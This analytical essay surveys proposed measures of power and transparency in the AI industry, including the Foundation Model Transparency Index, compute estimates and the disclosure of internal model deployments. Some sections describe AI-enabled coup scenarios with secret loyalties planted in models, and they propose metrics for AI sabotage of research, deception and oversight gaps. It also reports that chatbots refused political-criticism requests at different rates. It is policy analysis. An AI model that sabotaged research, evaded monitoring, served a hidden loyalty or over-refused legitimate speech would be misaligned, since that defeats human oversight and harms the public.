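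The developers put many of these facts in reports they wrote for the Index, so the Index surely affected when and where the facts appeared. It is much harder to show that being scored made companies more open. The researchers had no comparable group of unscored companies, and 14 companies chose to take part while five others did not. Companies also faced other pressures. Many had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, the EU was completing its AI Act, and some developers told the researchers they were taking part because their customers had asked about transparency.

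The 2024 results allow a rough test of whether a public ranking pushes companies to improve. If it does, the eight developers already ranked in 2023 should have been ahead of the six newcomers. They were only slightly ahead, with roughly 58 points against 57.5. Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from an audit of face recognition, where the contrast was much sharper. Three systems criticised in 2017 for working worse on some demographic groups had greatly reduced the disparities a year later, while two systems that were not in the first audit still had large ones.

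The one-point gap does not prove that ranking has no effect. Three of the six newcomers published their models' weights, compared with three of the other eight developers, and companies that publish weights tend to score higher anyway. The newcomers could also read the 2023 questions and prepare for them. Still, the result fits the possibility that companies disclosed more in 2024 simply because someone asked them directly and gave them a form to fill in.

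Companies may not keep up the disclosures they make when scored. AI21 Labs first disclosed the carbon emissions from training its model, 200 to 300 tonnes, in its 2024 report. In 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model and instead cited its cloud suppliers' environmental programmes.

In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Writing a report must raise a company's score, but companies willing to spend weeks answering 100 questions are probably more open to begin with. The researchers checked this using six indicators that writing a report should not affect, because the point depends on something already public, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others earned 3.5. So at least some of the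 gap reflects the kind of company that writes its own report.

Google's case shows how hard it is to determine why a company disclosed information. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised governments it would publish such information. Companies prepared their reports for the Index in May and June, and Google's covered Gemini 2.5. Google may have taken part because of the Index, the bad press, its earlier promises or its customers, and we can't determine which from its score of 41.

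Interviews might show whether the index influenced companies. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of technology companies, in which the researcher Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. We would learn more about the Transparency Index from a similar study than from another year of scores, particularly if it included the companies that dropped out.

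### Why the largest US developers scored in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46 and, along with DeepSeek, took the middle places, from fourth to ninth out of 13. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that these five companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

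That is plausible, but almost any middling score would fit it, and some of the details count against it. A company worried about its ranking would presumably pick up the easiest points, but OpenAI didn't name its compute provider, though it had earned that point the year before with two words. Meta fell from 60 to 31 even though it wrote its own report and, like every company, could respond to its draft score, so it doesn't seem to have tried hard to avoid embarrassment. Microsoft, another member of the Forum, declined to take part, which was a surer way to avoid a low score.

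The researchers know of no evidence that the companies coordinated through the Forum, and the results on individual indicators count against it. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. Meta's total was similar to theirs but came from a rather different set of disclosures.

Who a company sells to explains more about its score. The three top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about training data because they take on some of the legal risk when they build a product on someone else's model. IBM advertises its models partly as trustworthy. A person choosing a chatbot has less use for such details. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

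These companies probably earned middling totals because they have strong reasons to be secretive about some subjects and not others. Anthropic, for example, earned three of the 34 points for resources and 26 of the 36 for use and impact. Describing training data can help a copyright plaintiff, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Details of compute can help a competitor. Publishing usage policies carries much less risk, and large companies have staff to write them.

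The companies' reasons are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic gave the same reply for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that compute figures, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that describing training data could help people poison it.

Some of these concerns may be justified, but they don't explain everything the companies withheld. IBM disclosed enough to earn all 34 points for resources and has stayed in business, though its models are far smaller than Google's and its secrets perhaps less valuable. It is hard to see what a competitor would gain from an organization chart as coarse as IBM's, or what an attacker would learn from the name of OpenAI's cloud supplier. Companies have the strongest case for keeping technical details such as model architecture secret,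 and the weakest for withholding several of the facts that would help the public see who holds power over AI.

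## Indicators that measure who holds power over whom

A company that published all of those facts would still keep its power. IBM came first on the Transparency Index in 2025, yet few people fear its hold over AI. Midjourney scored well below OpenAI, but nobody would infer from this that Midjourney is more powerful. A developer could answer all 100 questions and still be a defence ministry's only possible supplier. Tracking power requires different indicators, most of which are unfinished or lack enough data.

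### Power over a particular actor

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index to measure who holds power over whom. It sets out what the index should contain and how experts could choose the indicators, but the index has no scores yet.

The design rests on the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 account of power as a relation between two actors. A has power over B if A can get B to do things that B wouldn't otherwise do. On this view, we can't answer how powerful OpenAI is without specifying whom it has power over.

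Dahl broke A's power over B into parts. A's *bases* are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or legal authority. They have no effect on their own, so the index would also record A's *means*, the ways A uses them to influence B. The *scope* is the set of B's actions that A can affect. For each of those actions, the *degree* is how much A can change the likelihood that B takes it. The index would also record what A gives up to exert the influence and what B gives up by going along with it.

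Suppose a government runs its benefits system on one developer's model and is drafting a law that would require an outside audit before each new release. The developer wants ministers to drop the requirement. Each side has some power over the other, so the pair needs two sets of entries. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Developer's power over the government | Government's power over the developer |
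|---|---|---|
| Bases | The model, and the engineers who keep it running | Authority to make law, and the contract |
| Means | Hints that it may not offer its next model in the country | Threatens to move the contract to a competitor |
| Scope | Whether ministers drop the audit requirement | Whether the developer admits auditors now |
| Degree | Likelihood rises from 20% to 50% | Likelihood rises from 30% to 90% |
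| Cost of exerting the influence | Lost sales and bad publicity | Months of disruption to benefit payments |
| Cost of going along with it | Weaker oversight and criticism in parliament | Staff time and some exposure of trade secrets |

The degree of A's power over B is the likelihood that B acts when A uses its means, minus the likelihood that B acts when A doesn't. The developer's degree is 30 percentage points and the government's is 60. That doesn't make the government twice as powerful, because dropping a law may matter far more or far less than admitting auditors.

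The paper defines the cost to B inconsistently. The text defines it as the cost of complying, but a diagram caption describes it as the cost of refusing. In the example, complying would embarrass the ministers for a week, while refusing might leave them without a working benefits system for months. The developer's leverage comes from the cost of refusing, so a finished index should record that as well as the cost of complying.

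The degree of power would be the hardest entry to fill in. Outsiders can count the contracts that companies disclose, but nobody can observe what ministers would have done if the developer had kept quiet. The ministers themselves may not know, and they have a strong incentive to say that they dropped the audit because of its cost.

Power can also work without any visible episode. If the ministers never draft the audit law because they expect the developer to object, there is no hint to record and no change of mind. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz later criticised Dahl on this point, arguing that powerful actors can keep an issue from coming up, and Steven Lukes added that they can shape what other people want. Kim and colleagues limit their index to power that someone exercises, although they say the framework could expand to address these criticisms. In one of their examples, a social media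 company changes people's political beliefs. An index of AI companies would need to include that kind of influence, since people ask chatbots about politics.

### Choosing the indicators

Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: technology companies, governments, universities, and civil society, which includes the general public. They judge that technology companies are gaining power over the other three, but they base this on broad trends, such as growing private investment, rather than on their own measurements.

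One recommendation is to choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which a group of experts works towards agreement through a series of surveys and interviews. After each round, the organisers circulate a summary of the ideas and how much support each has, and the experts can revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Early rounds would be open-ended, to check that the whole idea makes sense. Later rounds would cover which actors to include, what to measure and how to deal with missing data.

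Anonymity is attractive largely because the experts on this panel would have power over one another. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's money might hesitate to contradict one of its executives in a meeting. Even with anonymous surveys, technology companies would still help decide how to measure their own power, and experts can choose an indicator because it is convenient rather than because it is good. The paper concedes that proxies can be poor. For example, the number of press releases an organisation issues is an imperfect sign of how far it sets the political agenda.

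The paper recommends an index partly because politicians respond to measures that are easy to interpret, but it calls a single number for an actor's total power futile. Power over a university and power over a government may not be comparable, and people given a single number are tempted to count resources, such as money, and forget how the actor uses them. The planned index would therefore have a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors and a written report.

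If the index covered ten companies separately, along with the other three groups, it would have 13 actors and 156 relations, since each actor can have power over 12 others. With six entries for each relation, the experts would have to fill in at least 936 entries, and more wherever an actor can affect several kinds of action, and then keep them up to date. A smaller index of perhaps a dozen important relations, such as those between the largest developers and the governments that buy from them, would be more likely to be published.

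Kim and colleagues want to see which way power is shifting. They don't want equal power between all actors, since a government ought to have more power than a company over what the law says, so a lower reading is not always better.

### What market shares can show

Competition authorities use a much simpler measure. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the method: square each firm's market share, then add up the results. For four AI developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

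40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The maximum score is 10,000, for a market with a single firm. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest developer here contributes more than half of the score with 40% of the market. This market is roughly as concentrated as one with three and a third equal-sized firms, which would score 3,000.

US authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's December 2023 merger guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the score by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines still apply under the Trump administration, according to *MA Review in the AI Era*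 (2026) from ACT, a technology trade association.

When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the score rises by 2*ab*. If the two smallest developers merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400, well past the threshold. A developer with 40% of a market would exceed the 100-point limit by buying any competitor with more than 1.25%.

A score of 3,000 breaks no rule, because the thresholds apply to mergers. A developer that reached a 40% share by winning customers would never trigger them, and other parts of antitrust law determine whether an authority should act against it. Any market with five or fewer firms scores at least 2,000, so a market with only a handful of frontier developers would count as highly concentrated even if they shared it equally.

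The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. The four developers could argue that they also compete with hundreds of small software firms, and that together they have only half of this wider market. Their shares would then fall to 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Although the developers themselves had not changed, the score would fall to about 750, which is below the level US authorities consider moderately concentrated.

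The score also treats firms as independent if they have separate market shares. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, but the formula doesn't include that stake. It also leaves out a supplier's ability to cut off a developer's chips, and any powerful model that a developer uses internally but doesn't sell. The score of 3,000 would stay the same if the product changed from a writing aid into something that governments could not function without. It measures how a few sellers divide up customers, which is only one of the relations that Kim and colleagues want to describe.

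It does have two advantages over their design. Anyone with the market shares can calculate it quickly, and US authorities have agreed in advance what they will presume when a merger raises it above a set level.

### Estimating compute from outside

Compute may be a better basis than sales for comparing frontier developers, because a developer can train a powerful model and sell nothing. But the companies hold most of the compute figures, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that training compute is among the subjects on which they are most opaque. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, tries to estimate the figures they don't publish.

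Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the database counts the calculations computers perform in training a model, including later fine-tuning. If a company gives details of its hardware, estimating this number can be simple. Writer, for example, used 1,024 chips for 74 days of training. If each chip averaged 400 trillion calculations a second (an assumed figure), the total would be about 2.6 septillion calculations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). Researchers can also estimate the total from the size of a model and its training data. When a company publishes none of these details, they often have no basis for an estimate.

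On 2 December 2026, the research and data website Our World in Data reported that Epoch's database had 1,102 notable AI models and that about half had no compute figure. The highest estimate was about 940 septillion calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven models with the highest estimates. Many of the models without a figure are the newest leading ones, so Anthropic's absence from the top seven doesn't show that it uses less compute.

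Existing estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which can make calculated shares badly wrong. Suppose outsiders estimate that the four developers in the earlier example have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute, but the one estimated at 10 really has 300. Anyone relying on the estimates would misidentify the largest developer, because the one that seemed smallest would actually hold 77% of the total. The concentration score would be about 6,100 instead of 3,000.

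Epoch also estimates the capacity of data centres. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison can suggest how far apart two countries are in capacity, but one site doesn't show a company's total capacity, and its owner may rent it to someone else.

Shares of compute also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a company kept adding the same amount each quarter, its share of new capacity would fall by about 60% within a year.

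### The case for publishing training compute

Companies could remove much of this uncertainty themselves. In December 2026, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler of Our World in Data called for AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train their models. They point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that Altman and Amodei have both promised openness, and that Amodei wrote in September that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

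They want the figure mainly to understand how fast AI could advance. Companies can improve their models by using more compute or by finding better ways to design and train them, which the three call know-how. More compute requires chips, power plants and data centres, which take years to build and which governments or local residents can block. Know-how has no such limits, so if it accounts for most of the recent progress, AI could keep improving very quickly and governments would have little time to react.

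One comparison is with the Industrial Revolution. People at the time could see that the economy was growing, but to judge how far it could grow, they needed to know whether the growth came from longer hours and more workers or from better machines. Longer hours could add only so much because a day has 24 hours, while machines could keep improving.

The same figures are also relevant to who holds power, although that isn't the paper's main argument. If compute drives progress, the companies that can afford the most chips will tend to stay ahead, and whoever controls the supply of chips has leverage over them. If know-how matters more, a smaller company could catch up by discovering or copying a method, unless the leaders keep their best methods secret.

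Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish the requested figures by the end of the day, because they already track them for regulators. This makes delay harder to excuse than for something like a public system for reporting security incidents. No company has directly reported the compute for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline, and almost none of those models from the past year has even a rough estimate.

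Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had already asked researchers and engineers to report their compute consistently, for much the same reason. It added that the figures could help people forecast new AI abilities and give regulators a concrete basis for rules.

A published number would still need a common counting rule. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers count all the compute they use to develop a model, because a narrower rule would let them leave parts out. For example, some training methods involve many multiplications by zero. A developer could exclude these by arguing that they contribute nothing in theory, even though the chips carried them out. A developer that counted only the training run that produced the model would also leave out the compute used in abandoned trial runs.

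None of this is a good reason to wait. Two companies with different counting rules might publish figures that differ by a factor of two or three for the same work, which would be a nuisance but much better than a factor of 30. Google's objection about trade secrets is more serious, but it is weaker against publishing a single total than against publishing a full description of the hardware and the training run.

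Even an accurate total would leave out the compute a company uses for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic has started to publish a measure of how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Government pressure on AI companies

Governments also have power over developers, and the public knows even less about how they use it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The discussion covered government demands for information about users and for restrictions on what a model produces.

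Demands for user information can reveal a lot, because people tell chatbots things they might not type into a search engine. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages and passwords. In one US child safety case, investigators sought to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover FBI officer. Abdalla considers that request justified and suitably narrow, but warns that a government could misuse the same technique. How much a government can obtain depends partly on which conversations the company keeps.

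Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many of these demands they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. Demands to change a model's answers are much harder to trace. OpenAI has published its policy for handling government requests to remove or restrict content, but outsiders can't learn from the policy which governments have made requests or what they asked for.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review difficult decisions about online content, tried asking the governments. In 2026 it sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, describes the results as a member of the Board, and says that Meta had no role in the research. The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies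 to do any of four things:

- obtain users' prompts, or combined data about them
- obtain the answers that users received
- have a model produce, or not produce, specific information
- have a model promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims

Fifteen agencies replied, but none supplied the information. Twelve said they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said answering would cost too much, and didn't reply when the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held most of the information, citing national security among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal. South Africa's communications department never gave a formal response.

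These answers don't show that the agencies put pressure on anyone, and many may have made no requests at all. The Election Commission's answer is the most suggestive, since an agency with no dealings with AI companies would seem to have no trade secrets to protect. But the Commission may have just chosen a convenient exemption. The Board picked countries whose governments often make demands of social media companies, so even full answers would not have shown what is typical worldwide. The list doesn't include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

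The Oversight Board had earlier looked for signs of pressure in the models themselves. Its July 2026 report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, covered ten models from six companies. Researchers asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't, although the researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address. Some refusals to criticise Xi Jinping cited a supposed general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote the flyer about Donald Trump.

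In the Power Disparity Index, the degree of a government's power over an AI company compares what the company does under pressure with what it would have done without it. The 20-point gap can't be entered as the degree of those governments' power, because the Board only compared requests about different countries. The gap might come from government demands, biases in the training data or a company's general caution. The Board says that it can't determine the cause, and that a model's own explanation of a refusal is unreliable.

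The Board therefore wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to public use. It also wants them to publish their policies on demands that conflict with human rights law, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. Telling users would be especially useful, because a person who asks for a protest flyer and is refused currently cannot find out why.

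Counting formal government requests would miss restrictions that developers adopt without being asked. A developer that wants to sell its chatbot in a country with a law against insulting the king might train the model to avoid the subject before any official contacts the company. Its transparency report could then truthfully list zero government requests.

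## Indicators of what happens inside AI companies

Market shares leave out models that a company uses but doesn't sell, which may include its best one. Developers have each new model before their customers do, and may never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies could keep their most advanced systems for themselves, because a company that uses its best AI to build even better AI can pull further ahead of its competitors. Researchers call a developer's in-house use of its own models "internal deployment", and several groups have proposed indicators to track it.

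### Few people with a large AI workforce

Outsiders can judge the progress of public models by using them, but they can't use internal ones. They may not see the usual signs of a large AI project either, such as new data centres, if the company improves its AI mainly through better software. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues assume that better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third in a year. If a company used AI to speed up its research and cut it to a ninth instead, it would be making a normal year's progress every six months, and outsiders might not find out until long afterwards.

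Secrecy is more dangerous when the people who know the secret need nobody else's help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Similarly, an executive who wants to misuse a company's AI needs engineers to do the work. They can refuse, resign or call a journalist, but an AI system that takes over their job may do none of these things.

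In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but management rejects them, arguing that such limits would harm productivity. An executive could later order the AI to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would serve that executive while appearing to serve everyone.

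Executives may also reserve the best models for a small circle, citing security or productivity. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers getting unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually starting to use it for their own ends, perhaps without any bad intentions at first. Corporate wrongdoing normally involves many people and leaves a paper trail, but this group could run a large persuasion campaign on its own.

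Both papers rely on hypothetical cases, and Forethought's require AI far more capable than any that existed when it published them in April 2025. Automation could also make a company easier to watch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents produce detailed logs of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. But the company's leaders control the agents' logs and training, so these safeguards protect the public only if the results reach someone the leaders can't overrule.

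### What outsiders would need to know

Forethought wants developers to share five kinds of information:

- what their AI can do, including models that they use only internally
- who uses the AI, for what, and with how much compute
- the documents that describe how the AI should behave, and how well it follows them
- their safeguards against AI-enabled coups
- their own assessment of how likely such a coup is

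Information on who uses the AI is the most relevant to concentrated power. For example, if a regulator learned that one executive's office was using a tenth of a developer's compute, it could ask the developer why.

Ideally the public would see everything on the list. Where publication would be dangerous or expose trade secrets, Forethought wants the full version to go to a significant number of the developer's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

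Stix and colleagues propose sharing details of highly advanced internal systems with a smaller group, made up of the employees with access and selected government agencies. Before staff start to use such a system, the developer would prepare a system card summarising what the system can do and the company's safety work on it. The developer would also share the results of its tests for dangerous abilities and a usage policy setting out which employees and other AI systems may use the new system, and under what conditions. The public would get only an outline, such as whether an oversight board exists, largely because Stix and colleagues fear that more detail would encourage companies to race.

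The weakness of sharing information only with government agencies is that they usually answer to a head of state, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Legislators from opposing parties are harder to silence all at once, but they are probably more likely to leak the information.

### Fourteen metrics for automated research

A company could meet most of these requests with a few pages of general prose. Chan and colleagues propose 14 more specific metrics of AI research automation, the use of AI to carry out parts of the research that produces new AI. The metrics fall into four kinds based on how a company would collect the data, and each has a rating for how sensitive the information is.

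| Kind | Metric | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | How well AI performs on AI research tasks | Low |
| Experiments | How AI alone compares with people alone and with mixed teams | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | How often oversight systems catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | How models score on tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or deception | Low to moderate |
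| Experiments | How much less compute a given performance requires each year | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | How much staff use AI, and how much they think it helps | Low |
| Surveys | How far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions | High |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate |
| Operations | How many defects AI-generated work contains, by level of oversight | Moderate to high |
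| Operations | How often AI has tried to subvert real research | Moderate to high |
| Organization | How many researchers the company has, and how their performance varies | Moderate to high |
| Organization | How the company distributes its compute | High |
| Organization | What share of research spending goes on compute | Moderate |
| Organization | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | Moderate to high |

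Chan and colleagues want to track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people still control the process. They define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight people carry out. If AI agents start writing twice as much code but the company's reviewers check no more than before, the gap widens. A rising defect rate in AI-generated work would be the most direct sign of a widening gap, and it would be more worrying if AI were also taking part in more high-stakes decisions.

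Companies already publish many test results, since good results attract customers and recruits. They have much more reason to withhold the metrics that are relevant to control. Chan and colleagues give their highest sensitivity rating to only two of the 14 metrics, AI use in high-stakes decisions and the distribution of compute, because these reveal a company's strategy and resources.

### Measuring who is in control

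The survey on high-stakes decisions would cover choices such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide compute among teams and whether to release a model. For each decision, researchers would record what the AI did, from supplying analysis to making a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI was to the decision and describe how anyone supervised it. A company could add these questions to its existing approval forms.

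Survey answers would be subjective, and staff might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. The proposed questions also leave out how many people took part in a decision. If a chief executive who once consulted ten colleagues now consults only an AI, the survey would record the heavier use of AI but not the loss of the ten colleagues, which matters more for who holds power. Adding a question about whose agreement the decision required would fill this gap.

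Headcount is a simpler measure of how many people could object. Companies would report the number and seniority of their AI researchers by team, leaving out sales, legal and product staff. Outsiders can already make rough estimates from LinkedIn. A fall in headcount might only mean that the company has less money or a new strategy, and a steady headcount is weak reassurance. While AI can do most but not all research tasks, the people who do the rest become more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before it can do without them.

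The headcount metric also includes the spread of performance among researchers, which a company could estimate from salaries, code contributions or compute budgets. Chan and colleagues want to see whether AI is making some researchers far more productive than others. Compute budgets would also be useful because anyone who directs a large share of the compute directs a large share of the AI workforce.

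A breakdown of compute would show how much goes to training, testing, experiments, serving customers, and running AI for the company's own staff, which Chan and colleagues call internal inference. Internal inference will grow in any expanding company, so they compare it with the compute that serves customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown. If internal inference doubles while customer use stays flat, the company may be relying more on AI for its own research, although weak sales could produce the same pattern. The Transparency Index's compute indicator covers the teams that build and release a model, so a company could earn that point without disclosing its internal inference.

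Permission lists would state what human approval, if any, a company requires before its AI systems take each type of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. Chan and colleagues warn that this approval may be perfunctory in practice. It also matters who gives it. A rule that a person must approve every training run is a real check if that person belongs to an independent safety team, but hardly a check if that person is the executive who ordered the run.

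### Why the capital share can mislead

The capital share is the easiest of these metrics to calculate, because companies already track their research spending for budgets and taxes:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $1,000 million on research in one year, of which $600 million goes on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else. Its capital share is 60%. The next year it spends $1,200 million on compute and the same as before on the rest. Total spending rises to $1,600 million and the capital share to 75%.

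At least three different hypothetical histories of the second year would produce the same figure, so the figure alone does not show that AI has taken over work from people.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2, more AI agents | Year 2, larger training run | Year 2, compute costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and experiments | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Compute for internal AI agents | 200 | 800 | 200 | 400 |
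| Staff | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Other costs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Capital share | 60% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A company may spend more on compute because it is running more AI agents, doing a larger training run, or paying higher prices. Only the growth in AI agents suggests automation. A larger training run may leave the researchers' work unchanged, and higher prices mean the company pays more for the same work. The company might also just be wasting compute, as Chan and colleagues point out.

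The distribution of compute can tell these cases apart. Internal agents use a third of the research compute in the first year. In the second year, their share is two-thirds if the company has expanded its use of agents, a sixth if it has paid for a larger training run, and still a third if only the price has changed. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the two metrics to distinguish spending on training from spending on internal use.

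The capital share can also stay the same while power shifts. If the developer dismissed half its researchers and doubled the pay of the others, half the people who might have objected to a decision would be gone. The developer would still spend $300 million on staff, so its capital share would still be 60%.

Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the metric, which would estimate how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A developer that no longer needs researchers still needs people to make chips and run power stations, and those people can also refuse to cooperate.

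Most of the 14 metrics show automation only after it has happened, and they could make the last step look minor. If AI did 19 of the 20 tasks in a research project, the project might still move only as fast as the people doing the remaining task. Automating that task would raise the automated share only from 95% to 100%, but research could suddenly accelerate and the company would no longer need any researcher's cooperation. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate their automation if they feared government intervention.

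### Who has access to the best models

None of the 14 metrics covers how many people can use a company's best model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a table of 15 questions for developers. Because companies may not answer all of them, the paper also prioritizes four, one from each category.

| Category | Question to put first | Other questions |
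|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models' abilities differ from those of public models | How the two are related; how internal models score on tests of AI research; what share of internal inference they account for |
| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | What tasks the models do; whether they work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days |
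| Safety measures | What safety measures the company has in place | How it has tried to defeat its own safeguards; how the models score on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond | Which uses it prohibits; what rules apply to employees; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

Charnock and colleagues want to know roughly how many employees can use the internal models, how senior they are, and what tiers of access exist, if any. They expect this information to help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and the concentration of control over powerful systems, but it isn't among the four questions they would prioritize.

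They chose those four because the answers would be valuable and easy for companies to provide, and they defend most of the choices by noting that companies already disclose something similar or may have to under existing rules. That is a practical way to get companies started, but it favours information that companies have already agreed to disclose. The questions also mainly concern how a model might misbehave and how the company would catch it. A developer could answer all four well while three executives had sole use of its best model. The question about human review is a partial exception, since a company whose experts review most changes still has to employ them.

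Charnock and colleagues treat the details of who has access as sensitive, and a list of names would help a spy. But a rough count of people is enough to show how concentrated access is. A developer could report a range, such as fewer than 20 people, 20 to 200, or more than 200.

The number of employees with access to a model could mislead, because a thousand might use it with its normal restrictions while three can use a version without them. Forethought is particularly concerned about senior insiders who obtain these unrestricted versions, so a useful indicator would count the two groups separately.

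Charnock and colleagues also cover more models than Stix and colleagues, who count a system as internally deployed only if it is reserved for the developer's use. Under that definition, a company that sold access to a model and also used it to generate training data for the next one would have nothing to report. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the company's core systems, whether or not the public can also use it.

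They would rather see a separate report at least every 90 days than a new section in the system cards that companies publish with model releases. A company that never released its best model might never publish a card for it.

Developers have so far volunteered only fragments of this information. Charnock and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic that its staff were on average four times as productive with a model called Mythos Preview, and one by OpenAI that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Outsiders can't compare the two statements because the first is a productivity estimate and the second describes a task.

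### What Google published in October 2026

Google published a broader assessment of AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

The second finding is about human involvement, so it does not directly answer Charnock and colleagues' question about human review. Someone can steer an agent with one sentence and never read the code, and an expert can carefully review a change that an agent made entirely by itself. People can also stay involved in the research without having any say in when the company trains or releases a model.

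Even an exact percentage wouldn't show how many people are involved. Suppose 1,000 employees steer 9,000 of a company's 10,000 code changes one year, and 100 employees steer the same number the next. The company would report 90% both times, although a tenth as many people could notice something wrong. Outsiders would also need the headcount to detect the change.

Google's other finding is evidence that automation had not yet sharply accelerated its research by October. That could change quickly, and outsiders could detect a change more easily if Google repeated the assessment regularly. Chan and colleagues' metric on compute efficiency would also help. A large, sustained fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance could be a sign of acceleration, although it wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the better methods.

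A company could publish all of this every month without revealing whether 20 people or 2,000 can use its best model. Companies already control who can log in to their internal systems, so they could add the number of people with access with little effort.

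## Who receives the information and who checks it

A company that counted the people who can use its best model would still have to decide whom to tell. It could give the figure to the public, a regulator, an outside reviewer or its own staff, and these recipients can do very different things with it.

### What each recipient can do

If a developer cut its safety team's share of compute from 15% to 5%, the team would notice first, because its researchers would start waiting for chips to run their experiments. Employees are often the only people who can compare an official figure with what happens at work. They can also object, though they may lose their jobs for it.

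An outside auditor could confirm the 5% using company records that the public can't see, but auditors can usually only report what they find. A regulator can demand more records or impose a fine, but only where a law allows it. A large customer can ask for an explanation before renewing a contract, while someone with a monthly subscription can only cancel. If academic researchers get the underlying data, they can compare the figure with those of other companies and work out whether all the companies count the same way.

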